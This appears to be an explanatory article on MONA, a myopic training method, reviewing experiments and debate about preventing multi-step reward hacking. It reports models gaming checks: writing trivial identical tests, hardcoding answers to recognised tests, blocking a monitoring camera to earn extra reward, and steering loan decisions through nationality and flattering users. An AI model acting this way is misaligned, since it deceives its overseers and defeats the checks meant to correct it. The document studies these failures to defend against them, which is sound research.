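After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same easy test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, every test used the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model's program called Python's sorting function. Returning the input saves eight characters, and the penalty was 0.002 per character, so the easier test gained only 0.016 points. Later, the model with ordinary training wrote ten identical tests and a program that always returned the same value.

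Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on separate tests that the model hadn't written. MONA doesn't reward variety in tests, since ten copies of one correct test score as well as ten different ones. The MONA model probably wrote varied tests because the starting model already tended to.

The starting model, Gemini, was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

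In a second task, the model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from its own summaries. The designers constructed the data so that using applicants' nationality would raise the reward, although they didn't want the model to use it. With ordinary training, the model's decisions came to depend on nationality even though the summaries didn't mention it. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

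### How far ahead an agent can safely look

The third task uses a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. For example, the agent earns 0.94 if it takes 6 steps to push in one box, and 1.85 if it takes 15 steps to block the camera and push in both.

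The researchers calculated approval from the state values of a policy that pushed in exactly one box. They then varied how many steps of reward the agent considered, from 1 to 50. An agent that considered one step did what the designers wanted. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, even though they received the same approval.

Next, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the trick. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon, but it used the trick less than an agent with very noisy approval.

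When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons stayed safe. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest trick takes can't tell what the longest safe horizon is.

MONA might also have worked only because the agent never discovered the trick of blocking the camera. To rule this out, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked it. MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

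These experiments support the claim that short-sighted training removes an incentive, but the approval in the grid came from a policy that already behaved correctly. A real overseer may not know what the right behaviour is. The researchers also designed their tasks so that ordinary training would cause problems. In another task, with two bidders in a series of auctions, they expected ordinary training to lead to collusion, but the bidders tried it only briefly before returning to competition, which is also how they behaved under MONA.

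### When approval depends on the outcome

An overseer could improve their estimate by seeing what happens next. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a language model make the decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as the approval for that summary. The trained model's decisions then came to depend on nationality again, even though training was still short-sighted.

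This happened because approval now included every effect of the summary on the later reward, whether or not anyone understood it. The model couldn't coordinate with its own future behaviour, but it learned to write summaries that led the fixed copy to make the decisions with the highest reward.

The earlier proof about an imperfect overseer explains the result. If approval equals the return that some fixed policy actually gets, a MONA agent does at least as well as that policy on the measured reward. A developer could then calculate approval from the new policy, train again, and repeat. This is policy iteration, which in a finite task reaches the optimal policy for the measured reward, even if that policy involves tampering.

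The automatic step scores used for mathematical solutions also depend on outcomes. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explicitly rule out step rewards that developers derive from outcomes in a blog post also called *MONA*. Ratings given after a purchase made the shopping chatbot more honest, but they would be risky for the same reason if an agent could take several steps to make the outcome look good.

The paper places six kinds of approval on a scale, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

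| How the overseer estimates an action's usefulness | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Misses good plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a trick |
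| Finishes the task in a simulation or in reality and uses the reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the reward | Equivalent to ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second kind to be the right choice in many cases and used it for the main coding and loan experiments. The third is harder to classify because a prediction market doesn't wait for the outcome, but its traders profit by predicting the outcome correctly rather than by judging whether the plan is acceptable. When a reader raised this point, Farquhar and colleagues agreed that individual people might then no longer understand the agent's strategy.

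The MONA paper would allow some feedback from the world. For an agent that uses a computer, it recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This should prevent many simple mistakes and seems safe, because a single click has limited effects.

### A first test with learned approval

In practice, the overseer will often be a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in the camera grid with two small models. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it belonged to the trick. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

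| Training | Used the trick | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The run in the third row had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned to move boxes is unlikely to manage a trick that requires moving several in the right order. Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too poor to teach anything, and most settings had only one run.

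The learned overseer also had to be able to recognise the trick, because one of its two models was trained to predict it. MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise it. A better test would train the overseer only on what seems useful to people who don't know about the trick, and train the agent for much longer.

### Good plans that the overseer can't recognise

MONA's most obvious drawback is that the overseer may underrate an unfamiliar method that works, as in the second row of the table of three plans. A famous example comes from AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible,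 to learn with MONA.

In Go, the reward is exactly what the designers want, so a surprising plan that earns a high reward is a good plan. When the reward is faulty, such a plan may be brilliant or may be a trick that exploits the fault, and an overseer who doesn't understand the plan can't tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of plan. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the tricks could do and how likely training is to find them.

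An agent under this restriction could still outperform people, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have thought of themselves. The agent could also explain its action before the overseer scores it, or work faster and on a larger scale than people can. Explanations bring back some risk, since the agent can learn to write persuasive ones.

A reader of the blog post asked whether the overseer could choose the actions itself, which would make training unnecessary. Farquhar and colleagues replied that true performance had risen during training in both language-model tasks. In the loan task, the agent and the overseer started as the same model, so the agent had learned to do better than its overseer would have. The coding task is weaker evidence, because only the agent had instructions to program badly.

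The researchers proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, and for special cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward.

### Flattery takes only one step

MONA offers no protection when a single action is enough to earn undeserved approval. A chatbot that flatters a user gets the thumbs-up for that same answer, so it doesn't have to plan ahead. Training on ratings of single answers is already short-sighted, and that didn't prevent the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

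The coding task also allowed a one-step trick, in which the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The MONA model sometimes did this, although the penalty for long programs made it a poor strategy.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step tricks are usually easier to detect, and that each step can do only limited harm. This depends on the size of a step. An overseer can judge a single click fairly easily, but an agent can fit an entire hidden plan into a month of unsupervised work. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable agent, such steps might have to be quite short.

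A shorter horizon also doesn't always make an agent safer or less capable. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. This would happen if one path had rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other had −1, 10 and −100. A short-horizon agent can also carry out a long trick by chance if each step happens to look good, though the researchers consider this much less likely than finding the trick by optimising for it.

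### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted agents?

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training has few benefits to justify its drawbacks. One of his arguments is that such training can still produce an agent that thinks about the future, because to get high approval for the first step of a long project, the agent has to work out which first steps lead to success. Farquhar and colleagues share part of this concern. They say that an agent that has acquired goals of its own might choose one action that commits it to pursuing them later, even though its training never rewarded this.

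Ngo also pointed out that any approval signal can be converted into an ordinary reward with the same optimal policy. If M(s, a) is the approval for an action, the converted reward is

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × expected highest M in the next state

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation with M as the optimal action value. A far-sighted learner that maximises R therefore ends up choosing the actions with the highest approval. In the dead end, the approval of 9.9 for waiting becomes a reward of 9.9 − 0.99 × 9.9 = 0.099 per step, which is worth 9.9 if the agent waits forever. So a learner doesn't need a short horizon to arrive at a policy that follows approval.

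Supporters of short-sighted training accept this but reply that people wouldn't think of the converted reward without first working out the approval. They care about which kind of mistake people are likely to make. A slightly wrong reward for outcomes can make it worthwhile for an agent to acquire power or resources, because these help with almost any goal, whereas a slightly wrong approval score usually makes only one bad action attractive. A person judging the boat in Coast Runners, for example, wouldn't have approved of steering it in circles.

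Ngo answered that a person who watched the boat that closely could also have corrected an ordinary reward. The dog-training experiments give some reason to doubt this, because trainers kept praising correct steps even when their dogs were exploiting the praise. People seem better at judging actions than at setting rewards whose total an agent can safely maximize.

His objection that MONA makes the overseer's judgement harder is more difficult to answer. Suppose an agent sends an email whose value depends on the reply. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait and reward the agent if a good reply arrives. Under MONA, the overseer has to judge the email before anyone answers it. Waiting for the reply would make the judgement easier, but approval would then depend on the outcome. If a series of actions had misled the overseer into liking the result, the overseer would approve of every action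 in the series.

The MONA experiments are relevant to this dispute because ordinary training and MONA used the same scores in the coding task, but only ordinary training taught the model to write useless tests. The experiments provide less evidence about MONA's downside, because checking a short test requires much less foresight than judging the first week of a research project.
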